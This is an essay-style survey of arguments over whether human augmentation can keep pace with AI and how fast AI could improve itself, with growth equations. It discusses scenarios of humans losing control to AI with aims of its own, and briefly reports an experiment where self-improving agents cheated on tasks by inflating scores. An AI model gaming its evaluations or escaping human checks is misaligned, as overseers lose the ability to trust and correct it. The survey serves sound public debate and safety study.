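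### McCaleb's deadline

The software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued in *We have to Upgrade* (2023) that people have no good alternative to augmentation. He thinks that AGI is inevitable and that unaugmented people will lose control soon after it arrives. He also expects any alignment between AI and human aims to be unstable, because the systems will keep changing and become much smarter than people. Even if people did keep control, he says, the worst of them would have far more power to do harm. McCaleb concludes that the future can go well for humans only if they become superintelligent. He wants them to become wiser too, and hopes for technology that could reduce fear and heal trauma.

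If McCaleb is right, augmentation is necessary, but it might still be impossible or come too late. He roughly estimated that AGI was three to four years away and that people would lose control two to three years after that, which would be around 2029. He expected a real upgrade to take about 15 years, which would put it around 2038.

McCaleb wanted people to close this gap by slowing AI down and putting more money and researchers into brain-computer interfaces. He also hoped that AI would help with the science. That could bring augmentation sooner, but AI good enough to do so might also bring the loss of control sooner. His plan needs augmentation research to speed up more than AI progress does.

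### Everyone a chief executive

Ball expects each person to have an AI assistant with expert knowledge of every technical field, and later to direct the equivalent of a company with ten, a hundred or a thousand staff, as a chief executive does. Technical skill would matter less, and success would depend more on how many goals people pursued, how good those goals were, and older advantages such as charm and connections.

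Ball focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as headphones that detect the brain's electrical activity. The signals are crude, but AI is good at finding meaning in such signals. He imagines a system that could detect the connections between ideas in someone's mind, including some the person was barely aware of, and turn them into a finished essay within seconds.

The AI might also benefit from this connection. People know how to do many things they cannot fully explain, and Ball suggests that AI may need access to this tacit knowledge to become more capable. If so, people would keep some of the leverage workers and soldiers have today, at least until AI learned what they know.

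Ball thinks augmentation is "likely the only way" for people to keep up with the information and complexity that AI will produce. He says nobody knows whether it will be enough, and that a breakthrough in the design of ordinary software might let people keep up instead. He worries most that people may not be able to refuse augmentation. Those who merged with AI would probably outcompete those who did not, "perhaps comically so", and he expects governments would eventually have to protect the people who opted out.

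### Augmentation that improves itself

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce applied Good's argument to human beings. In this form of recursive self-improvement, more intelligent people could design better changes to the human genome, and the people who received those changes could design better ones still.

If the changes were made only to embryos, each cycle would take a human generation, and Pearce expects the gains to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He puts more hope in adults who edit the genes in their own cells. If each cycle raised people's abilities by 10%, doubling them would take between seven and eight cycles, which is about 180 years at 25 years a cycle but less than eight years with yearly cycles.

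Pearce gives an example of how the process might begin. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning, and the mice learned better but became more sensitive to pain. A person who tried the same change might also edit a second gene to reduce the pain. That edit could have its own side effects, and each further edit would multiply the complications. Pearce expects people to manage this by using AI built for specific tasks to simulate many combinations of edits before anyone tries them. Smarter people would then use better software to plan the next round. He concludes that humanity would be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion.

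The speed of this process would depend on how well simulations could replace human trials. Pearce accepts that proper trials would take decades, and he expects some people to experiment on themselves before those trials finish, probably with some tragic results. If people had to wait for the trials, the process would lose most of its speed advantage over editing embryos.

Engineers whose implants gave them better memory and concentration might design better implants, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. As with Good's machines, though, this would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each gain made the designers proportionately better at producing the next one.

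Pearce also has to explain why AI would not improve faster than people, since he acknowledges that software is much easier to copy, edit and test than a genome. Part of his answer is that people would use AI to improve themselves. He also argues that digital computers are not conscious and that the fullest form of intelligence requires consciousness. If he is wrong about that, people who improved themselves biologically could still end up far behind AI.

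### Matching AI or directing it

These writers hope to preserve different things. Chalmers and McCaleb want people to become superintelligent, and Pearce expects them to. Ball and Blania mainly want people to be able to understand AI and use it for their own purposes. Musk has argued for both at different times.

| Advocate | What augmented people would have | What the argument most depends on |
|---|---|---|
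| Vinge | A future as their own successors | Building on human minds is easier than building AI from scratch |
| Chalmers | Equality with the machines | People who join with AI, or become software, can share its growth |
| Musk | A faster link to AI, and perhaps the power to set its aims | The interface is the main limit |
| Altman | A place on the same team as AI | People who join with AI share its growth and its interests |
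| McCaleb | Superintelligence of their own | Better interfaces can arrive before people lose control |
| Ball | The ability to choose goals and have AI pursue them | People can use AI's abilities as their own |
| Pearce | The leading role in an intelligence explosion | Augmented people can improve themselves quickly enough |

People who only wanted to direct AI would be like a chief executive, who has to understand enough to recognise a bad plan and insist on a better one, but doesn't have to read every email in the company. Musk's comparison between human and computer speeds matters less for them, because someone can communicate a choice between two plans with a single bit but may need months of thought to understand what each plan would do. A device that improved their understanding would help them more than one that only transmitted their instructions faster.

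Augmentation might be useful even if it let people keep up only briefly. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* doubted that the available enhancements would let people keep pace for more than a few weeks or months, but thought enhanced people might make better decisions at the start, for instance about how to align the first AGI. Brain-computer interfaces might also let American and Chinese leaders check that they were telling each other the truth about a treaty on AGI.

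## The case that augmentation cannot keep pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, would like people to become much more intelligent, but they don't expect this to let people keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that an augmented person could match a machine in principle. However, they think unrestrained AI will reach any given level of ability long before augmented people do.

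They regard augmentation as a young technology, and as much more constrained than AI as a way to produce ever greater intelligence. They don't list the constraints, but some are easy to see. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy the blood supplies. Surgeons also have to keep the patient alive and well throughout, so they can't discard a failed design and start again the next day as AI developers can.

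### What an implant would add to a screen

Musk's case for implants assumes that the link between people and computers is too slow. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that screens already provide a fast link into the brain. People absorb information well by reading, so an implant that only delivered more data would add little. To beat reading, it would have to connect in the right way with a person's thoughts, unspoken beliefs and existing skills.

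In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. People reading English take in 28 to 45 bits per second. The nerve therefore has at least two million times the capacity a reader uses, so a second channel of the same kind would not make anyone read faster.

An implant that wrote knowledge straight into the brain would avoid this limit, but its designers would need to know how brains store knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" of thought, belief and experience. A 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), supports this view. In the survey, 70.5% of participants thought long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength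 of those connections. But they disagreed about which physical features someone would have to measure to read a memory, and at what scale. Only 45.6% thought a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure would be enough to recover a specific memory, and 32.1% thought it would not.

Engineers can sometimes build a working implant without knowing the format. A cochlear implant stimulates a deaf person's hearing nerve with a crude version of the natural signal, and many users learn to understand speech through it. But the implant only restores hearing, and users still have to learn from what they hear the same way everyone else does.

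Skills may be harder to transfer than facts. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another person. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain.

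The comparison with screens might not apply to another kind of implant. *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) proposes artificial links between different sites in the same brain, which no screen can provide. Because both ends of each link would be in the same brain, engineers might not have to translate between brain and machine. Whether the extra connections would make anyone think better is unknown.

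Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that progress in decoding the brain could help AI first, because AI researchers might pick up half-understood ideas about how brains store knowledge before biologists had learned enough to augment anyone. AI researchers have borrowed from biology before. As Zheng and Meister note, image-recognition systems copied the way the visual system repeats the same small circuit across the whole field of view. Researchers can try such an idea in software and drop it if it fails, but nobody can responsibly put a half-understood device into a healthy person's brain. How much this matters depends on how much AI researchers still have to learn from brains, and recent language models have advanced mostly without new findings from neuroscience.

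### The brain as the slow part of the pair

An older objection is that even if engineers solved these problems and built an excellent interface, the brain would limit the machine attached to it. Musk agrees that people communicate slowly, but he blames their fingers and mouths. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think that thought itself is slow.

One way to measure human output is to count the information in a person's choices, including only differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, with about five characters in each. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at about ten bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

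If fingers were the limit, people should be much faster at tasks that don't need them. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube before putting on the blindfold and solving it. In one record attempt, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the player had to absorb 65 bits to identify the right one, at a rate of about 12 bits per second. That is close to the typist's rate, even though the player had not yet started turning the cube. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about ten bits per second, and say he could just use a telephone instead.

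On this view, an implant would do little to help an architect who spends an hour describing a school to an AI system. She spends most of the hour working out what she wants, and the implant could not send a design she had not yet thought of.

The figure of ten bits per second is uncertain. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 39 bits per second for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so an inner stream of plans or meanings could be faster. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, people would be a billion times slower than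 the trillion bits per second that Musk gives for computers.

An implant that reads the brain faster might also send things the person did not mean to say. Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain's language system when it is only one of several the person is considering. The person still has to choose a word and confirm it. An implant that skipped this step would be faster, but its output would be a prediction of what the person was going to say.

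When a person and a machine work together, the person's speed limits how fast they can finish. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which the machine works for 90 and the person for 10. If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 19 minutes. If it becomes a million times as fast, the job still takes just over ten minutes, because the person's share has not changed. An implant that doubled the person's speed would then cut the total to about five minutes. A rival AI that made the person's decisions itself would not have this limit. The pair could catch up only by giving the person fewer decisions, which would not help if the aim is to keep people in charge.

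The person may still be worth waiting for if they contribute something the machine cannot. When Musk suggested merging with machines to stay relevant, The Conversation published a reply that accepted that people could make such a contribution in the early stages. In its example, an airport guard has an implant that scans thousands of faces for security risks. A tiny change to someone's appearance might fool the software but not the guard. As the software improved, though, there would be less reason to keep a human in the system.

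Chess went through something like this. For some years, a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner who overrules one usually makes the move worse. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. When a town decides what kind of school to build, its residents can contribute aims even if they don't improve the plans.

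In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that sending more data into the brain would not make people think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that make sense of the data, which include almost the whole brain. By then they would have built an artificial mind, which could run just as well outside a skull as inside one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a person could one day download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same thing ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers.

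### Cyborg horses and the Model T

Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. They accept that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car. But they argue that the racing car would come first, even if work on the horse had begun twenty years before the first mass-market car.

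The comparison between horses and cars works well as an argument about engineering. Designers who add an engine to a horse have to keep the horse alive and able to carry the engine, constraints that a car's designers don't face. An engine good enough to let the horse keep up with cars would also work without the horse. Starting earlier would not have helped the horse's designers much, because they would have had to wait for the same engines.

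The horse comparison works less well as an argument about who stays in charge. Horses lost their jobs to cars, but riders became drivers. A driver can choose where a car goes without being able to run as fast as it does. The comparison puts people today in the horse's position, but they could be in the rider's. Yudkowsky and Soares put them in the horse's position because they expect AI, unlike a car, to have aims of its own. If they are right, people need some way to control AI or give it better aims, but the comparison does not show that people must match its abilities.

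In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) answers people who cite the fate of horses against his view that AI will not make human labour worthless. Unlike horses, people can operate and own the new machines, and owners of AI may also want to buy things from other people. These differences are real, but they protect people only while they keep their property and the owners still want what other people can offer.

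The horse's history is discouraging. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, tractors and motor vehicles improved gradually until they could replace horses in general. The US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. So the replacement took decades after the Model T, but it spread beyond the jobs that cars did best.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning that there will always be some work at which they are least far behind. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's answer that this law of trade did not guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory. Suppose an AI system costs a dollar an hour to run and does ten times as much filing as a clerk. An employer would then pay the clerk at most ten cents an hour. The clerk could still find work but could not live on the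 wage.

### Whether people need to match AI

Some advocates of augmentation could accept all this, because they only want people to be able to direct AI, or to make better decisions before it overtakes them.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that smarter people could be useful without matching superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes augmenting researchers to one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These researchers would work on the alignment problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is solvable but beyond today's scientists. They compare today's scientists to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from one that only seemed convincing. More intelligent researchers might notice when they were fooling themselves. Like Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Soares expect augmented people to keep ordinary human motives.

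Such a group could misuse its abilities, as Vinge's early reader feared. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but they think it is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, their abilities rise slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

The plan depends more on having enough time than on equality with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want many augmented researchers to have years or decades for the work, and do not expect them to win a six-year race against the AI industry, so they would halt AI development first. Some supporters of augmentation hope only for a few weeks or months of better human judgement, which would fall far short of what the plan requires.

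Yudkowsky and Soares also give a partial answer to people who only want to direct AI. Directing AI depends on recognising bad plans, and they think researchers cannot check whether an AI system's proposal for aligning AI would work. Even where people could check, they would need between one and two hours to read a 40,000-word plan at the rates Zheng and Meister give, and a fast AI system could produce many more plans in that time. But in their answers on augmentation, Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss how able people would have to be if AI already had the aims its developers intended. People might then direct systems far more capable than themselves without checking every plan, and the main danger would come from whoever set those aims.

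### Help from AI, and brains run as software

Augmentation's late start would matter less if AI sped up the research, as McCaleb hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI built for biotechnology might help. They consider a case in which AI systems less capable than people provide the medical technology to raise human intelligence well past Einstein's level. They still doubt that the augmented researchers could design a safe superintelligence in time if AI companies were racing to build an unsafe one, so their objection does not depend on augmentation arriving slowly. However, they do not estimate how much time specialised AI could save, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to augment people while AI development continues under some restraint.

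Whole brain emulation is a more direct reply, because an emulated person would share the machine's advantages in speed and copying. At a thousand times normal speed, ten bits per second would become ten thousand. Further changes might remove other limits. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* notes that human working memory holds only about four or five chunks at once, and that digital minds could hold more. The horse comparison fits this case poorly, since the emulated person would run on the same kind of machine as the rival AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention emulation in their answers on keeping pace.

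Emulation may come too late to help. The median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected the first emulation of a tiny worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The median respondent also put the chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to build a working emulation at about 40%. These are guesses, and AI that did much of the neuroscience could bring the dates forward. But the worry about decoding the brain would then be stronger, because researchers who could copy useful parts of a brain in software might put them into AI systems long before they could run a whole person.

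## The case that AI progress will stay slow enough for people to adapt

Some economists, computer scientists and philosophers doubt that AI will soon pull far ahead of people, a possibility that advocates of augmentation and their critics mostly accept. They expect AI to keep improving, perhaps quickly, but gradually enough for schools, courts and companies to adjust. If they are right, people would not need brain implants by a particular date. They could raise their abilities through ordinary tools and training, and change the rules as problems appeared.

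The dispute is mainly about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the opposing view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the direction of change in each claim while doubting the speed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion rest on assumptions about growth that lack adequate support.

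### Improvements that get harder to find

Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion has two parts. Optimisation power (*O*) is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance (*R*) is the system's resistance to improvement. Intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to one divided by the other:

*dI/dt = O / R*

If recalcitrance stays constant while a system puts some of its growing intelligence into improving itself, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may grow too, because a system will probably make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes:

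*dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)*

As *I* gets large, its growth rate settles at the constant *a/c*, so it grows by about the same amount each year. After ten years, a system that doubled its ability every year would reach 1,024 times its starting level, while one that doubled in the first year and then added that same amount each year would reach 11 times.

Benthall uses prediction, which nearly every intelligent activity requires, to show why recalcitrance might rise. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions, because they are by definition whatever it has not learned from data. That leaves better data, which the system has to get from the outside world.

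Benthall says this is not decisive, and it has two weaknesses. First, his result depends on effort and recalcitrance rising at the same rate. If a system twice as intelligent could supply four times as much useful effort, for instance because its owners could also afford to run more copies, growth would be exponential again even with rising recalcitrance. Second, his limits apply to a program working alone, whereas an AI company buys chips, collects data and designs each new model afresh. Recent training methods have also eased the data limit in mathematics and programming. Developers have a model attempt many problems whose answers a computer can check, then train it on the successful attempts, so they get useful data without collecting it from outside the data centre.

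*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a September 2026 experiment that gives some direct evidence. The company Weco AI let an agent rewrite the code of an AI research agent for eight days, keeping a rewrite only if it scored better on hidden tests. Of 99 rewrites, seven beat every earlier version, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had needed two years to build an agent that scored 0.749. Two of the seven gains came within the first six attempts and the other five took 79 more, as expected if the easy discoveries came first. But the later gains did not become steadily rarer. Weco also had an improved agent do the rewriting, which is the real test of whether self-improvement speeds up. That agent kept finding gains, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than the agent Weco's engineers had built.

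### Naam's estimate of the loop

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On a simple reading, a 10% improvement in AI would now lead to a further improvement of only 1–2%, so the gains would die away much faster than in Chalmers's example. Naam thinks this would be true even if AI did all the research and coding.

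OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held steadily, using ten times as many tokens would yield about 25% more experiments. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, adds that running many agents in parallel mostly helps them finish sooner and does much less to help them solve harder problems. The gains may stop as the number of agents grows. Models that predict an explosion usually assume much larger gains from extra agents than experiments have found.

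The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they find AI progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last. They infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

These figures have weaknesses. The number of experiments is a poor measure of research if AI helps people choose better ones, and a shortage of chips could hold the number down however good the AI was. Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. In November METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. This weakens Naam's case but does not refute it, because one large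 speed-up could still lead to smaller ones. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the estimate.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the change to be sudden. Smith reports that Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. In both fields a computer can check many of the answers, so a model can practise thousands of times. If Patel is right, measurements taken before AI matched the best researchers would be of little use for predicting what happens afterwards.

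### Intelligence that depends on a whole culture

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible. In his summary of the essay, which *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes, he denies that general intelligence exists. He sees the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he says most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in brains. He thinks people's environment now limits them more than their brains do. A mind far better than Einstein's would still need laboratories, instruments and colleagues.

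Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves, but in the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet* he says this does not usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. For example, if AI designed new drugs a hundred times as fast, the queue for clinical trials would grow, and patients would get few of the drugs any sooner.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One difficulty for Chollet is that chimpanzees raised in human homes have the same books and tools around them as children but don't become scientists. So brains matter a great deal, even if culture does too. AI models also start with much of human culture, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

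The results of 2026 count against Chollet's argument in mathematics, where a system needs little from the outside world beyond what people have already written down. His argument remains much stronger for medicine, engineering and politics. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers and give results in hours or weeks, but the largest ones need chips and power stations that people still have to build.

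*Lossy self-improvement* applies a similar idea to AI companies. It predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will prevent runaway progress, since adding more agents and computing power also adds more waste and repetition. It borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder.

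### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Every self-improvement loop needs a signal to identify which changes are improvements, and that signal takes the place of someone's judgement. In programming, a test can provide the signal. Salvaggio argues that progress on tasks that can be checked this way does not show that models are getting better at the other skills they would need to improve themselves, such as deciding what to test.

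He also warns that a closed loop could degrade. Agents copied from one model tend to have the same ideas, so they may converge on the same tasks and repeat their mistakes. His main evidence is a study that gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference. The agents designed the experiments, ran them and judged the results, and the people who wrote the papers graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

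Weco's experiment is a partial answer. The improved agents also did better at weather forecasting, which had not been used to select them. If the loop had only amplified its own noise, its gains should have disappeared on unfamiliar work like this. On a separate set of tasks, the share of runs in which an agent cheated by raising its score without doing the job properly fell from 55% to 32%. However, Weco's staff chose the tasks and kept the deciding scores hidden from the agents, so people still supplied the judgement that Salvaggio thinks the machines lack.

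Models may acquire that judgement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found similar limits in his own research on agents, but he thinks developers could overcome them soon, and his argument does not depend on the limits remaining.

### Progress spread over many firms

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a sensible investor that this could work.

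The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to augment human intellect with computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents. They used their own tools to build more tools, years ahead of almost everyone else, but they never became radically more productive. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

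Hanson also listed conditions that keep a winner from getting far ahead, such as competitors copying each other's ideas, using common standards or depending on one another for supplies. He thought information leaked more easily in the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions, which is one reason no single group took everything.

Yudkowsky largely agreed with the list but added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work. In his view, this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse made Engelbart's engineers only slightly better at inventing the next device, while a better AI model can do more of the work of building its successor.

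AI development in 2026 supports both views. Weco built its research agent on models from Anthropic and Google instead of training its own, so useful improvements are coming from outside the leading companies. But AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI, and companies have more reason to keep secrets. Salvaggio reports that METR could not publish its most useful evidence about Anthropic's progress because Anthropic thought it might help competitors. Ideas have often spread when engineers changed jobs, and they may spread less if AI does more of the research inside each company.

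Even if Hanson is right, his argument is more about who gains power than about how fast AI improves, since ten companies of roughly equal strength could still improve AI too quickly for any legislature to keep up.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, make the best-known case for gradual change in "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be important in the way electricity was. *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* summarises their view that adoption would be slow even if someone built true AGI, because organisations take a long time to fit a new technology into their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners first had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them.

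Narayanan updated the argument in September 2026, when people were reading an Anthropic chart of automated research as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He replied that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that automating every task still does not automate the whole process, let alone speed up progress. His main example is software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users benefit.

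Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task. An AI system can write a payroll program, but someone has to notice that two departments count overtime differently and get them to agree. He also points out that individual researchers have become more productive while scientific progress as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown, because researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

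The software industry partly undermines the claim that adoption will be slow. Programmers handed most of their typing to AI within a year or two, far faster than factories took up electric motors, though benefits to users have come more slowly, as Narayanan predicted. The argument is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it, without approval from a hospital or ministry. If they advanced quickly while everyone else adopted AI slowly, the public would have less experience with the AI it was dealing with.

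### Absorbing AI as it appears

Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has described a gradual takeoff that would suit augmentation well, in which AI arrives as a series of specialised systems and people absorb each one as it appears. A doctor might learn to work with a program that reads scans, and a few years later with one that suggests treatments. By then she would know from experience when the first program tended to be wrong. Her abilities would grow as the machines improved, and she could stop using any one program without losing the others.

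*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts something similar in AI research, at least at first. It describes a "cyborgian" stage in which researchers and increasingly capable agents solve problems neither could solve alone. But it suggests that the present diminishing returns may apply only to current methods, and that capable systems might eventually find better ones.

Unlike the specialised tools in Sandberg's picture, today's leading AI systems are general, so one new model can change programming, mathematics and legal work at the same time. The doctor would have to learn the strengths and faults of a new general assistant every few months, instead of having a few years with each specialised tool. Some of what she had learned about the last assistant would no longer be true.

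### Losing autonomy without an explosion

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) claimed that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement in AI, and that experiments produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. The paper came before Weco's experiment and METR's estimate, and its claim is now out of date, but those later results still fall well short of an intelligence explosion.

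El Louadi's figures were open to question even then. He pointed out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But the best models were already close to the test's maximum score of 100, so gains would have shrunk however fast AI was improving.

His other concern, like gradual disempowerment, does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He thinks talk of superintelligence distracts governments from the power that a few companies already have, and cites an estimate that four firms control 90% of computing power. People who augmented themselves with ordinary AI tools would depend on companies like these for their new abilities. A lawyer who had used an AI assistant for ten years might be unable to run a case without it, and the supplier could raise the price, change what it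 helps with or withdraw it.

Even without an explosion, AI might not stay near the human level. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith predicted that the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" whether or not an explosion came first. Even Benthall's constant growth could be fast, since his equation doesn't limit how much a system gains each year.

Narayanan thinks the slow human part of the process keeps people in control. He argues that they don't have to approve every task, as long as they check the work at enough points and someone funds research into understanding and controlling AI. He thinks the danger is fully autonomous self-improvement, which would remove those checks, and that it would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence. Companies could also remove the checks one by one to save time, long before any AI system could build its successor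 alone.

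## How fast AI could improve itself

The checks on AI research that Narayanan relies on take human time, so they will be harder to maintain if AI improves very quickly. The speed of improvement depends on whether AI's growing contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have studied the same balance in ordinary technology, and their equations help identify the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating.

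### The growth exponent

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation:

*dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>*

Here *A* is some measure of an AI system's capability, *dA/dt* is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, *r*, determines how much each gain speeds up the next one. If *r* is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so capability grows by the same percentage every year, like compound interest. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth slows.

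Above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The curve then climbs towards a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The asymptote means the equation must stop fitting at some point before that date, but it could fit well up to that point, just as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of an animal population that later runs short of food.

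### Crowded researchers and harder ideas

To explain where the exponent comes from, recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

*dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>*

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for crowding, since researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52%. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve by about 24% if *β* is 0.4, and by about 43% if *β* is 0.8.

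A team of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower percentage progress. Jones argues that technology has kept growing exponentially because it let the population grow, and a larger population produced more ideas.

AI could replace population growth in this account. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let *A* stand for their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power. The labour available is then computing power, *C*, multiplied by efficiency:

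*L = CA*

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

*dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>*

If computing power stays fixed, *δC<sup>λ</sup>* is a constant, and the equation has the same form as the first one, with a growth exponent of 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, because the extra labour from more efficient AI then outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

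If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the growth exponent is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles. If *β* is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling. These values are only illustrative. The table shows efficiency over time in both cases and for ordinary exponential growth, with *A* = 1 at the start and *k* = 1 per year.

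| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Asymptote |

The date of the asymptote comes from adding up the time that each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the growth rate at that point:

∫<sub>1</sub><sup>∞</sup> *A*<sup>−1.2</sup> *dA* = 1/0.2 = 5 years

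With an exponent of 0.8, the same sum is infinite, so there is no asymptote and no explosion in the mathematical sense. But efficiency still rises 32-fold in five years, which could be too fast for many institutions.

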